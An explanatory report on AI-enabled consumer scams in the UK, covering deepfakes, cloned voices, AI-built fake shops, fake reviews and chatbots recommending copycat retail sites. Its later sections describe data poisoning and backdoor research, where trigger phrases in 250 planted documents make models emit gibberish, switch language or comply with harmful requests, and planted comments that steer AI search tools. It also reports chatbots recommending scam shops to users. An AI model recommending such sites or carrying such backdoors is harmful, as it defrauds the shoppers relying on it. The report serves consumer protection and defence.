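# The National Trading Standards watchlist of AI-powered scams

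## What National Trading Standards warned about

The AI Scam Watchlist lists the artificial intelligence (AI) tools and techniques that criminals use to defraud consumers. National Trading Standards (NTS), the body that funds and coordinates national and regional enforcement of consumer law in England and Wales, launched it on 1 October 2026. The announcement, in Friends Against Scams' *Scam Alert* (2026), came with advice for consumers on protecting themselves and a survey of how UK adults feel about scams. Friends Against Scams is a public awareness scheme that the NTS Scams Team has run since 2016.

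According to NTS, criminals use AI to "supercharge" their scams. Most of these frauds predate AI. Criminals were already running fake shops, posing as relatives in trouble and inventing investment schemes. Faking a convincing shop front, a familiar voice or a famous face once took skill or money, but AI now lets fraudsters do it with ordinary software.

NTS names four techniques in the announcement, "from digital humans and cloned voices to deepfakes and AI-generated images". The wording reads like a set of examples, so the watchlist itself may well be longer.

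### How the techniques work

All four depend on generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. It learns patterns from a very large number of existing examples and uses them to create new material when a user types a request or supplies a photograph or sound clip. A few words or a short audio clip can be enough, according to *How to avoid AI scams*, a guide from Saga, a company that serves people over 50. Saga also points out that the tools are freely available online and have many genuine uses. This makes it hard to keep them from criminals, because the same program can make adverts for real and fake businesses alike.

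A deepfake is an AI-made video, image or recording that shows a real person saying or doing something they never did. *5 ways AI is being misused to fuel online shopping scams*, from the consumer association Which?, describes one common method. The fraudster takes a real video of someone, uses software to slightly alter their face and body movements, and adds a different voice, so that a real person in a real setting appears to deliver a false message. Fraudsters often choose someone whose financial advice people already trust. Age UK's *AI scams* gives the example of Martin Lewis, the broadcaster and personal finance expert.

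Voice cloning uses a recording of someone's voice to generate new speech that sounds like them, including sentences they never spoke. Criminals need only a sample, which they can take from social media, according to a Friends Against Scams factsheet on deepfakes. The NTS Scams Team has also seen criminals record people during friendly "survey" calls.

Scammers usually use AI-generated images to show goods that do not exist or that look much better than what the buyer will receive.

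"Digital humans" is the least familiar of the four terms, and NTS does not define it in the announcement. It usually means a lifelike person created from scratch by software, with a face, voice and gestures, who can present a video or appear to hold a conversation. A deepfake copies a real person, who can help a consumer catch the fraud by denying involvement. For example, a celebrity can publicly deny having endorsed an investment, and a daughter can confirm that she never made the call. A digital human need not resemble anyone, so there may be no real person to issue a denial.

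Which?'s *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares* describes accounts that fit the term, although Which? calls them influencers. The accounts show AI-generated craftspeople promoting handmade goods. One such figure on Facebook later became a different influencer, who sold chopping boards and then coasters. The matching TikTok account linked to a website that sold ornaments under another name. Unlike a real craftsman, who has a reputation under one name to protect, whoever ran these accounts could change the face, the trade and the shop at any time. After Which? reported the accounts, TikTok removed those on its platform, YouTube labelled some of the videos as AI-generated and Meta, which owns Facebook, said it was investigating.

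Other public advice covers techniques outside these four. Saga's definition of an AI scam, for example, includes fake messages. The older advice to look for bad spelling and clumsy English in scam emails is much less useful now that any fraudster can have a chatbot write a fluent message in a bank's usual tone.

Criminals can also use the same tools to impersonate consumers to banks and lenders. Friends Against Scams warns that a criminal with a few photographs and a voice clip can get past the voice recognition that some banks use on the telephone, or fool the photo checks that lenders run when someone opens an account. The criminal then takes out loans in the victim's name. The victim may never receive a suspicious call or message, and may first learn of the fraud from a debt collector or a letter about an account they never opened. In a related method, fraudsters combine real and invented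 details to create a fictitious person, known as a synthetic identity. The Independent cautions that even snippets of personal information can be enough to build one.

### What the survey can and cannot show

In survey figures that NTS published with the watchlist, almost half of UK adults (47%) find it increasingly difficult to know what is real on the internet. About a quarter (24%) feel overwhelmed by the growing sophistication of scams, which NTS links to the growth in AI. Some people have changed their habits, with 31% now checking emails, messages or websites more carefully and 19% avoiding certain online activity because they are concerned about scams. Most (62%) are confident that they could spot a scam made with AI, while 35% think AI will make scams even harder to spot in future. Only 27% worry about becoming a victim themselves, but 79% are concerned that a friend or relative could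 fall for an AI-enabled scam.

These figures are best treated as rough, because the Friends Against Scams alert doesn't name the pollster or give the sample size, fieldwork dates or question wording. Without those details, readers can't work out the margin of error or tell whether "confident" includes people who are only fairly confident.

Even with full details, a survey of this type would measure opinions, worries and self-reported behaviour. It cannot show how many people have encountered an AI scam, how many lost money to one, or whether the number is rising. Someone who failed to recognise a deepfake could still report being confident that they can spot one.

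Part of the gap between 27% and 79% probably comes from the question. Asking people about their friends and relatives covers many more people than asking about themselves, and worrying about one elderly parent is enough to justify a yes.

The 62% figure is more doubtful than the others. EMARKETER's *AI scam fears could cost online retailers younger UK shoppers this season* cites a poll by the bank Barclays in which just 36% of UK consumers were confident that they could spot an AI scam. Two sound surveys that ask the same thing are unlikely to differ that much, so the wording or the method probably explains much of the difference.

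Tests of what people can actually do are more informative. Which? commissioned the polling company Deltapoll to survey 514 UK adults online between 6 and 9 March 2026. Each participant watched three videos from a pool of two real and two fake ones. One video had visible distortion around the speaker's hands, which were also unrealistically proportioned, but Which? warns that deepfakes are becoming harder to spot with the naked eye. The test was narrow because it used only four videos, and a different set might have been easier or harder.

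The research company Public First ran a similar exercise with adverts, reported in *1 in 4 UK adults say they have lost money*. It showed people a mix of real adverts for the banking app Revolut and fakes it had made with off-the-shelf AI tools. On average, they judged five in eight correctly, compared with the four expected from guessing. More than half mistook at least one genuine advert for a scam. The share who felt able to spot a scam advert almost halved after the exercise, which suggests that much of the confidence people report in surveys like the NTS one has never been tested.

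### What NTS is and what it can do

NTS mainly funds and coordinates trading standards work. It prioritises and allocates government grants for national and regional work, according to its *Consumer Harm Report 2021*. Local councils' trading standards services do most of the consumer law enforcement in England and Wales, dealing with matters such as unsafe products, underage sales and dishonest traders. A town's council is the natural body to deal with a builder who cheats customers there, but NTS exists largely for cases that fit no single council's area, such as a gang that works across three counties or a website that sells to the whole country.

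Councils hold the legal powers. Their officers can demand documents, make test purchases and enter business premises, and the councils can prosecute. NTS funds specialist teams that do this work on a larger scale. These include regional investigation teams, an eCrime Team for online offences and the Scams Team, which issued the two AI warnings earlier in 2026.

The cases in National Trading Standards' *News Articles* (2026) show the arrangement in practice. In September 2026 a court in Manchester sentenced a van trader after an investigation by Salford City Council's trading standards team, supported by NTS. The same month Teesside Crown Court finished sentencing a group of 22 people who had pressured homeowners across the North East, Yorkshire and North Lincolnshire into overpriced and often needless building work. Twelve went to prison, for a combined 63 years and three months.

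Results like that depend on British courts being able to reach the suspects, which they often cannot do in online fraud cases. In February 2026 a judge in Leeds sentenced a man for laundering more than £580,000 from a computer support scam, in which callers charged people for unnecessary repairs. Over £2 million from that scam went to fraudsters overseas.

The police and trading standards services collect scam reports separately. Report Fraud, which replaced Action Fraud, is the national reporting service for fraud and cyber crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The City of London Police, the lead force for fraud, runs it. The Citizens Advice consumer service handles scam reports on behalf of trading standards services, as Powys County Council explains in *Report a scam*. A shopper whose coat never arrives could reasonably go to either service, or just complain to the bank, so no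 single set of records covers every fake shop.

Which? doubts that the trading standards system can do its job. Its *Trading Standards in Crisis* (2025) lists limited resources and expertise among the system's weaknesses, along with a lack of shared intelligence, reporting and accountability. In the BBC's *Scammers using AI to lure shoppers to fake businesses*, Sue Davies of Which? called trading standards teams "severely under-resourced and not well-equipped" to deal with bogus shopping websites, many of which could be escaping investigation. Which? campaigns for reform of the system, so it has an interest in criticising it. Still, its criticism helps explain why NTS puts so much effort into public warnings, which cost little and can reach people investigators will never have time to help.

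Councils then pass the warnings on. In February 2026, about two weeks after NTS reported that criminals were cloning voices, Northumberland County Council told its residents to report suspicious calls (Lepone, 2026, *Residents reminded to stay alert amid AI phone scams*).

### The warnings that came before

Before the watchlist, National Trading Standards (NTS) published five warnings on its news page in less than a year. On 25 November 2025, just before Black Friday, it warned about glowing reviews for disappointing goods and about fake online adverts. On 19 December it warned about copycat websites that overcharge drivers for road tolls, and on 30 December about subscriptions that people had taken out without realising. On 5 February 2026 it reported that criminals were cloning older people's voices to set up direct debits, which give a business standing permission to collect money from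 a bank account. On 9 June it warned that criminals were "poisoning" AI models so that chatbots recommend scam websites.

AI appears in the news page's summaries of the February and June 2026 warnings, but in none of the three summaries from 2025. The watchlist therefore reflects a concern that became prominent in NTS's public messages during 2026.

AI-powered scams remain one concern among several. In the month of the launch, Friends Against Scams carried alerts about scams that criminals can run without AI: rogue traders looking for storm-damaged roofs in Wrexham, false calendar entries that lead to a password-stealing page, and callers who make a police force's number appear on the victim's phone.

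The summaries of sentencings and convictions that National Trading Standards listed between January and early November 2026 do not mention AI. Most concern building work, goods that never arrived, false certificates and money laundering. This is only weak evidence that AI plays little part in consumer fraud, because cases can take years to reach sentencing. On 6 November 2026, Bristol Crown Court sentenced a man for fraudulent trading between February 2023 and March 2024. At that pace, someone who began using cloned voices in scams in early 2026 might not be sentenced until late 2029.

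## Fake online shops built with AI

A fake online shop is a website that takes money for goods that never arrive, or sells poor goods under a false identity. Most of the detail on AI-built shops comes from journalists, consumer groups and the advertising regulator rather than court cases. In October 2025 the BBC investigated two fake shops that did send goods, the jewellery seller C'est La Vie and the clothes seller Mabel & Daisy.

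### Two family businesses that did not exist

According to C'est La Vie's website, a couple called Eileen and Patrick had run the shop for 29 years in Birmingham's Jewellery Quarter. Photographs showed them smiling in branded shirts in front of a counter of jewellery. The returns address was in China. Mark Lee, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Birmingham, looked at the site for the BBC and thought the images "a little bit too perfect and staged to be real". Lee explained that fake pictures used to be easier to spot because the software rendered hands poorly. The shop's operators never replied to the BBC, so the finding that they used AI is based on how the pictures look.

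Shoppers found the site through Facebook adverts. According to the adverts, Patrick had died and a grieving Eileen was closing the business with an 80% clearance sale, although the website still presented the couple as running it together. Buyers described what arrived as "lumps of resin" and "plastic junk". Within hours of the BBC's first approach, a notice on the site said that everything had sold out and the business had closed. The shop then changed its name to "Alice and Fred" and later changed it back.

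Mabel & Daisy claimed to be a mother and daughter's clothing firm that had traded in Bristol since 2022, but it had an address in Hong Kong. The two shops together had more than 500 one-star reviews on Trustpilot.

Returning goods cost buyers a large part of what they had paid. Justyne Gough spent £40 on a floral dress from Mabel & Daisy that looked nothing like the picture, and the shop told her it would cost £20 to return. She eventually got £20 back. Another customer, Emma, tried to return a £50 jacket that was far too big. The shop told her to keep it and offered a smaller one for another £10.

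Buyers from similar shops had the same trouble. Citizens Advice helped a woman who had paid £35 for a jacket from a company supposedly in Covent Garden. Posting it to China would have cost her about £15. *The bogus boutiques ripping off shoppers*, Walsh's investigation for Which?, reports the case of Heather Harris, who paid £120 for two blouses. Harris turned down refunds of 15% and then 50%, and spent £27 posting the blouses to China. The parcel never cleared customs and came back five months later. Postage in these cases was between about a fifth and a half of the purchase price, so a partial refund could look like the better deal.

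Fake shops also harm people whose names or contact details they use. In the BBC's *'AI scammers stole my business name'*, Deanna Newman, who runs a real C'est la vie Jewellery in Ontario, Canada, describes a month of constant messages from angry strangers demanding refunds. Some people sent condolences on her husband's death. Newman posted a video to prove that she was a real person and redesigned her website, but still believes she is losing sales. National Trading Standards' November 2025 warning, *6.4 million UK shoppers scammed after clicking on a fake ad*, reports that some operators put a previous customer's details on the shop's contact page, so that customer gets the complaints.

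### Copycats and false shopfronts

Trading standards officers in North Yorkshire receive complaints about these shops. North Yorkshire Council's *Increase in shoppers being duped by AI ‘High Street’ scams* (May 2026) describes websites with pictures of happy customers and familiar-looking shopfronts in London and other British towns. AI generates the pictures and text, and the sellers are mainly in China. To show how easy such images are to make, the officers used AI to generate a picture of shops in Scarborough and published it with the warning.

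About 20 residents a month were complaining that they had thought they were buying from a genuine UK business. The council called this a growing problem but gave no earlier figure for comparison. It also mentioned sites posing as "well known" retailers, but most of its detail is about shops that never existed. Walsh found a local example of these called Marlow York, whose site showed a traditional shopfront inside York's city walls with the shop's name on the sign.

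Strictly speaking, a copycat site imitates a particular real retailer. Ramsey (2026), in *Beware sneaky copycat shopping websites*, investigated one for Which? in November. A member of a Which? scam alerts group saw an advert for what seemed to be Marks and Spencer (M&S) while playing solitaire on an iPad. It led to a fake M&S site showing heavily discounted clothes in pictures that looked AI-generated. The site's location was hidden, but some of the services behind it were in China, and Which? traced five of the images to a clothing website based in Hong Kong.

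The business name and address on the fake M&S site also appeared on 22 other sites that used AI-generated images to sell cheap clothes. This suggests a single operator but doesn't prove it, since anyone can copy a name and address from another site. Some customers reported receiving poor-quality clothes and being told to return them to China. Others said they had ordered after seeing an advert on a reputable news site and received nothing.

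Copycat sites are also a problem outside Britain. The security company Netcraft said in 2025 that it had found 100,000 AI-generated websites impersonating almost 200 brands, as McCarty Carino (2026) reported for the American radio programme *Marketplace*. Netcraft's analysts look for signs of AI in a site's code, such as leftover to-do lists and emojis that a human programmer would rarely include.

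### Fraud, misleading practice and who can act

People call all sorts of disappointing websites "scam shops", but the law treats them differently depending on what the seller did.

*Jewelry Buyers Duped by AI Scam Website* (Jeffay, 2026) describes how Seren Cardiff, a fake online jewellery shop, took customers' money and never sent their orders. A social media post said that the owner was closing the Cardiff boutique for personal reasons and selling stock at up to 80% off. One customer later ran the pictures through a reverse image search, which finds other places where a picture appears online, and discovered that they came from other websites. Taking money for goods with no intention of supplying them is fraud under the Fraud Act 2006, which covers dishonestly making a false representation in order to make a gain or cause someone a loss.

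C'est La Vie did send goods, and sellers that do so can argue that they are legitimate. Ivy Luna UK, one of the shops in Walsh's investigation, told Which? that it was a legitimate business working with a partner in China to offer more designs at accessible prices. It was describing dropshipping, a method many honest shops use, in which the shop holds no stock and a supplier posts each order to the customer.

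The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* bans misleading commercial practices, including false information about a product or trader that is likely to lead an average consumer to buy something they otherwise would not have. A false Birmingham address and an invented bereavement could both qualify. A trader who advertises goods at a price must also give an identity and business address, and omitting them is unfair even if it didn't affect anyone's decision to buy. Marketing that causes confusion with another trader's name or trade mark can also break the Act, and this applies to the fake M&S site.

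The prosecutor does not have to prove dishonesty for any of this, although traders have a defence if they took all reasonable precautions. Selling resin in the name of an invented widow may well be fraud too, but it is difficult to prove what an unknown person in another country intended.

Real retailers can also use AI to make real goods look better than they are. WiggyDog, a trading name of UAB CommerceCore, advertised a toy dog with footage that appeared to show "real and/or AI-generated puppies", in the words of the law firm Wiggin. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the industry-funded regulator of UK advertising, ruled that the advert exaggerated how lifelike the toy was. WiggyDog had already withdrawn it and was reviewing its procedures, according to another law firm, Osborne Clarke. The advert was misleading, but nothing in the ruling suggests fraud. Buyers also have a simpler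 remedy than they would against a fake shop because, according to Which?, the Consumer Rights Act entitles online shoppers to a full refund when an item doesn't match its description.

The legal category affects who takes the case. The police handle fraud, which victims report to Report Fraud. Councils' trading standards services have a legal duty to enforce the ban on misleading practices in their areas, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the national competition and consumer regulator, may also enforce it. Trading standards can prosecute fraud as well.

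Fraud carries up to ten years in prison, and a misleading practice up to two. Prosecutors have to bring a misleading practice case within three years of the offence or one year of discovering it, whichever ends sooner. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its global turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher, according to MyLawyer's *Unfair commercial practices*. Such a fine is a serious threat to a company like WiggyDog's owner, but much less of a threat to someone who trades under a borrowed address and can quickly change the shop's name.

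The ASA can rule against an advertiser without knowing who it is. Its ruling on Henry's Boots concerned advertising that said a bootmaker called Henry was retiring after more than 30 years and showed an invented newspaper front page about his farewell. The ASA understood that Henry was not a real person and that the pictures of him were AI-generated. "Person(s) unknown" ran the shop and did not reply.

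Other sellers were also silent. Velora London claimed to be in Covent Garden and advertised a merino wool jacket, but the ASA saw no evidence that the jacket contained any merino. Luxelle-London told customers that its owners, Margaret and Edith, wanted more time with their grandchildren, and the ASA found no geographical address on its site. Marble Muse gave a London address, but when the BBC complained about the company, the ASA noted that the address appeared to be a home on a housing estate and that returns went to a warehouse in Asia.

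In March 2026, the ASA ruled against Charmfay Shop, a clothing seller. Osborne Clarke explains in a note on the ruling that an advertiser has to show its claim is true, so staying silent doesn't help, and the ASA could uphold the complaint without examining the garment. Enforcement is weaker, as the ASA tells the seller not to repeat the advert and refers the matter to a compliance team. The ASA acknowledges in *Buyer beware* that when one such website comes down, similar ones quickly appear and the adverts return.

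Only one of these rulings on shops posing as British, the one on Henry's Boots, discusses AI. The rulings on Velora London, Luxelle-London and Marble Muse describe much the same deception without mentioning AI. Either those sellers used ordinary photographs, or the ASA didn't need to ask how they made the pictures, because a false address is misleading regardless.

### What a fake shop needs

AI has cut the cost of building the website more than anything else. A fraudster once had to learn web design or hire someone, then hope for enough sales before complaints brought the site down. McCarty Carino reports that AI can now generate dozens of official-looking sites in a day. Charles Henderson of the security company Coalfire told McCarty Carino that the scam was the same but now cost less to run on a large scale. Ready-made shop-building services had already removed much of the work, and 11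 of the 20 suspect shops that Walsh examined used the same one. Many of the 20 claimed at least ten years in business, but most of the websites were only a few months old.

Before AI, fraudsters could get product photographs cheaply by stealing them. The pictures on Seren Cardiff's site were stolen. Shoppers can search for the original of a stolen picture, but an AI-generated one has no original to find and can show a garment that nobody has ever made. Operators often lose this advantage by using the same picture in several shops, which is partly how Which? connected the fake M&S site to others.

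AI helps fraudsters mainly by creating evidence for a shop's family history, since the story itself was always easy to invent. To produce photographs of Eileen and Patrick in their shop, a fraudster would once have needed two actors and a set. Which? found a site called Bristol Threads that claimed to date from 1988, with questionable pictures of its store and job adverts for shop assistants that Which? believes are fake.

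Getting shoppers to the site still costs money, because platforms charge to show adverts even when AI writes them. Avery & Rose, another shop in Walsh's investigation, had posted more than 2,500 sponsored adverts on Meta's platforms since July 2025, compared with 170 from a genuine boutique over the same period. Fraudsters can also pay to appear above the search results. McCarty Carino nearly bought a hair product from a fake site that Google had listed first as a sponsored link, but noticed an extra letter in the web address just before paying. Some shoppers now arrive through a chatbot's recommendation, which costs the fraudster nothing per visit.

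A fake shop built with AI still needs an account with a payment company to take card payments, and the buyer's bank can still refuse the transaction. Which? tried to order from six of the suspect shops and failed at two. The researcher's bank flagged one as a suspected scam, and the payment to the other ran into a problem.

Fake shops that send something have to pay for the goods and postage. Which? paid £200 for the clothes it received, and apparently identical items were available on online marketplaces for less than £40 in total. Walsh says this is "not a giant profit", and the sellers also had to pay for adverts. Few people who receive a polyester shirt sold as linen will order again, so the sellers need a steady supply of new customers.

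### AI-generated reviews

Shoppers rely heavily on reviews, which are the part of a fake shop that AI can write most easily. NTS warned in November 2025 that criminals were using paid individuals, automated accounts and now AI to produce fake reviews on a mass scale. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), people who tried to tell real product reviews from AI-written ones were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. AI models did no better. The participants tended to be too suspicious of praise and were especially poor at recognising fake complaints.

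How criminals use this ability is less clear. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) looked for signs of AI in 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. They compared reviews from the week before and the week after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a model or cut its prices. As a baseline, they used reviews that Trustpilot had linked to a confirmed transaction or experience, because these are harder to fake.

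Unverified ratings fell slightly after each release, whereas they should have risen if businesses were using AI mainly to praise themselves. The share of one-star reviews rose by about a third of a percentage point relative to verified reviews, and the share of five-star reviews fell by almost half a point. Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms were attacking their competitors. They also acknowledge that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise, which would leave mostly fake complaints on the site. Their method cannot show how many reviews AI wrote in total.

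Fake shops can avoid Trustpilot's filters by displaying reviews on their own pages. Several sites that Walsh examined showed ratings of 4.7 or 4.8 stars, supposedly based on thousands of reviews, with a link that went nowhere. NTS has also seen criminals generate whole review websites that rate a generic vacuum cleaner or air fryer above the big brands. The ASA has since ruled against a supposedly independent guide of this kind, which had removed the brand names from four vacuum cleaners and promoted an imported generic one.

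Fake shops get bad reviews on independent sites. The one-star reviews of C'est La Vie and Mabel & Daisy came from people who had paid, and a shop's operators can't delete them. But the operators can start again under another name. The ASA has seen operators do this once bad reviews build up, and cheap AI websites make it easier.

### How many shoppers and how much AI

The most widely quoted figure is from November 2025, when NTS warned that 6.4 million people in the UK had lost money to a scam after buying something through a fake online advert. The research company Censuswide surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,001 UK adults between 1 and 7 October 2025. Of those who shop online, 14% said they had been scammed after buying through an advert on a search engine or social media. Reviews were a deciding factor for 54% of the online shoppers, and for 73% of those aged 25 to 34.

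National Trading Standards (NTS) did not explain how it got from 14% to 6.4 million, but the calculation can be reconstructed from another of its figures. It estimated that adults had bought 107,293,658 disappointing items, at an average of two each, which implies a population of about 53.6 million adults. Fourteen per cent of them would be 7.5 million. The 6.4 million figure fits if NTS applied the 14% to about 46 million people, or 85% of adults, presumably its estimate of how many shop online. Sampling error alone would then give a range of roughly 5.6 to 7.2 million.

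NTS gave no time period for the 6.4 million figure, so it may include people who lost money years ago, before these AI tools existed. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as a scam, and some may have included a poor purchase from a lawful seller. The figure also covers all fake adverts, including those made without AI.

Bank records are more reliable but cover less. Ramsey reports that purchase scams, in which the goods never arrive or differ significantly from the advert, made up over two fifths of the bank transfer fraud losses of TSB's customers. These customers lost £2.3 million in 2026 up to mid-November, and the average loss in clothing scams was £175. The figures exclude card payments and do not separate scams that used AI from the rest.

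Citizens Advice counted 17,744 complaints about clothing and footwear in 2025, up 21% from 14,620 in 2024. Several news reports linked the increase to AI. Fisher (2026), in *Fashion Complaints Hit 18,000 as AI Supercharges Retail Scams*, wrote that fashion retailers' rising use of AI had contributed to the complaints, and LBC reported the same. Citizens Advice's consumer expert, Jane Parsons, made the more modest claim that AI "makes it easier for scammers to trick people", and the charity gave no count of complaints involving AI.

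The breakdown of complaints suggests that AI played a limited role. The largest groups were about faulty goods (3,222), failed or late deliveries (2,360) and trouble returning unwanted items (2,079), all familiar problems with ordinary retailers. Another 2,569 complaints concerned things people had bought in a physical shop. Only one in 13 complaints, or about 1,365, involved a scam. Even if there had been no scam complaints in 2024, and AI had played a part in every one in 2025, they would explain less than half of the 3,124 increase in total complaints.

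That ceiling could be too low if some complaints about fake shops went into other categories. A shopper who receives a badly made jacket and can't afford to post it to China might report faulty goods or a problem with returns, without knowing that the picture on the website was AI-generated.

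## Scam websites recommended by AI chatbots

In June 2026, NTS and Ask Silver, a free service that checks suspicious messages and websites, issued a warning titled *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*. According to NTS, chatbots were recommending copycat sites that took payment and sent nothing, and these sites were getting hundreds of visitors a day as a result.

Many people could come across scam websites through AI chatbots. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that more than half of the 4,189 UK adults surveyed by Which? in September 2025 use AI to search the web.

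### What Ask Silver found

Ask Silver found the copycat websites through users of its checker. Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026) reports that Ask Silver then asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags. ChatGPT replied with products, prices and links to its sources. Some of the links led to fake versions of the shoe retailer's website, with discounts of up to 80%. ChatGPT also linked to a copy of the homeware chain Dunelm's website.

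Russell & Bromley was an easy brand to imitate in early 2026 because fake sites had no genuine one to compete with. Administrators took over the company on 21 January, and Next bought the brand. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) quotes Anna Jones of Ask Silver, who pointed out that Russell & Bromley no longer has its own official website, although customers probably still search for one.

NTS listed five copycat addresses as examples, four imitating Russell & Bromley and one imitating Dunelm, but did not give a total. It named only one chatbot, ChatGPT, but also referred to "other large language models". It did not say how many questions Ask Silver had asked or what share of the answers contained a scam link.

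The figure of hundreds of visitors a day is hard to interpret. NTS did not say who measured it, whether it applies to each site or to all of them together, or how many of those visitors paid for anything. Outsiders usually have to estimate a website's traffic, and identifying the visitors who came from a chatbot is even harder.

Ask Silver also has a stake in the story, because the warning recommends its checker and Friends Against Scams, the NTS awareness scheme, hosts a version of it. But the fake sites did appear in ChatGPT's results, since OpenAI told Retail Gazette that it had removed them from its search index. Next said it had been working to get the sites taken down.

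Shoppers elsewhere have lost money this way. In Tom's Guide's *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT* (2026), the American journalist Amanda Caswell describes ordering a swimsuit and shorts from what looked like a popular brand's official website. When nothing arrived, Caswell contacted the real company, which had no record of the order.

### Poisoned training and manipulated search

NTS blamed the recommendations on data poisoning, which means planting material in the text an AI model learns from to change its answers. The large language model behind a chatbot learns largely from text on the public web and keeps what it has learned until the developer trains it again. A poisoned model could therefore give bad answers even when it isn't searching the web, and deleting the fraudster's web page would not fix it.

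Most popular chatbots can also search the web while they answer. The chatbot sends a query to a search index, selects some of the pages that come back and passes their text to the model, which writes a reply with links. A fraudster who gets a fake shop into those results can influence the reply without affecting the model's training, so the bad recommendation should stop once the company drops the page from its index.

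Honest businesses also design web pages so that AI tools will pick them up, a practice called generative engine optimisation. It can take very little effort. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) describes how a technology journalist published an invented claim to be a champion hot dog eater among journalists on a single page of a personal website. Several major search tools then repeated the claim.

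A chatbot can also get a web address wrong without any interference. A model with little information about a small company may produce an address that only looks right. If nobody owns that address, a fraudster can register it and wait for visitors.

### Which explanation fits

Ask Silver's Jones was more cautious about poisoning than the NTS headline, saying only that it was possible. Retail Gazette described poisoning as putting malicious content into information that AI systems "may draw from", often through cloned web pages. That description is broad enough to include search results.

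The published evidence points more to manipulated search results than to training data. ChatGPT cited the fake shops as sources, as it does with pages it has looked up. OpenAI responded by removing them from its search index, which would not affect anything the model had learned in training.

The timing is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. If fraudsters built the Russell & Bromley copies after the company collapsed in January, poisoning would have required OpenAI to collect those pages, train a model on them and release it in under five months. Some of the copies may be older, but poisoning is still a slow method for a fraudster whose website may not last long, because it takes effect only when the next model comes out.

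Other research confirms that bad search results are enough to mislead AI tools. *SafeSearch* (2025) tested tools that search the web and found that unreliable websites appeared in their results fairly often and could lead to unsafe answers. Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams* describes an experiment in which researchers used short planted comments to steer three open-source research tools. They ran it in a simulation to keep the comments off the real web, and did not attack any commercial chatbot.

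Training can't be ruled out as a source of scam addresses, however. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) tested models on writing computer code. Without web search, they inserted malicious web addresses in response to 50% of its test prompts, and with search the rate fell to 29%. Because this was a specialised coding test, the figures don't show how often a shopper would be misled. They do suggest that models can absorb scam addresses in training, even if nobody planted them deliberately, because training data drawn from much of the web will include some scam pages.

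Asking ChatGPT the same question with web search turned off would help to show where it got the fake Russell & Bromley addresses. If they still appeared, they probably came from its training data. NTS did not report running this check.

The remedy depends on whether the chatbot's recommendation came from a search index or from poisoned training data. A company can remove a fake shop from a search index as soon as it learns of the shop. Poisoned training data is harder to fix, because the developer has to find the planted documents among billions of others or train the fault out of the model afterwards.

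### What the poisoning study tested

To support its warning, NTS cited research showing that a fairly small number of documents can poison "even the biggest" models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) is by Souly, Rando and colleagues, most of whom worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute.

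Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training text. Even 0.1% of a large model's training text is a vast amount, so bigger models seemed safer. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and to write normally otherwise.

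One hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked on models of every size, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

The researchers also taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and taught others to comply with harmful requests that they would normally refuse. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the total. When the researchers gave the language-switching model more clean text, the effect slowly weakened.

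This is good evidence that poisoning takes fewer documents than experts had thought, but weak support for a claim about shopping, because none of the experiments tried to make a model recommend a website. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. Shoppers also won't type a fraudster's secret phrase, so the trigger would have to be something they do type, such as a brand name. But a well-known brand already appears on many genuine pages, and the planted documents would have to outweigh them.

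The researchers also didn't test whether the fault would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. They state that they "do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks". The largest model they trained from scratch was small compared with today's leading chatbots. They also altered a larger commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they used a service that lets customers train their own copy on examples they supply. A fraudster can't use that service to change the public version of ChatGPT.

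### How often AI search returns scam sites

Several companies have measured how often chatbots give out bad web addresses, and their results differ widely. In 2025, Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family for the login pages of 50 major brands. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbots Frequently Get Login URLs Wrong, Netcraft Warns*, 34% of the suggested addresses were inactive, unrelated or potentially dangerous. Many of the addresses were unclaimed, so the danger was mostly that a criminal could take them over.

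In June 2026 Netcraft ran a new test on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which searched the web. It asked about the login pages of some of the world's largest banks and retailers and collected 2,905 answers. This time it counted only links to sites that attackers controlled, and found them in 1.7% of answers, or about 50. Perplexity returned the most. The first link in one Copilot answer was a page imitating the login of the American bank Wells Fargo. In another case, an AI search tool recommended a fake shop when asked about the official website of the department store Kohl's.

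The two results can't show whether chatbots are getting safer, because Netcraft changed both the tools and what it counted. Netcraft thinks the errors increasingly come from current web pages, which also fits the search explanation for the sites Ask Silver found.

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, ran a test that was closer to ordinary shopping. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock, with questions such as where to buy a brand and whether it had regional websites. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% gave the link without comment and 9% warned against the site.

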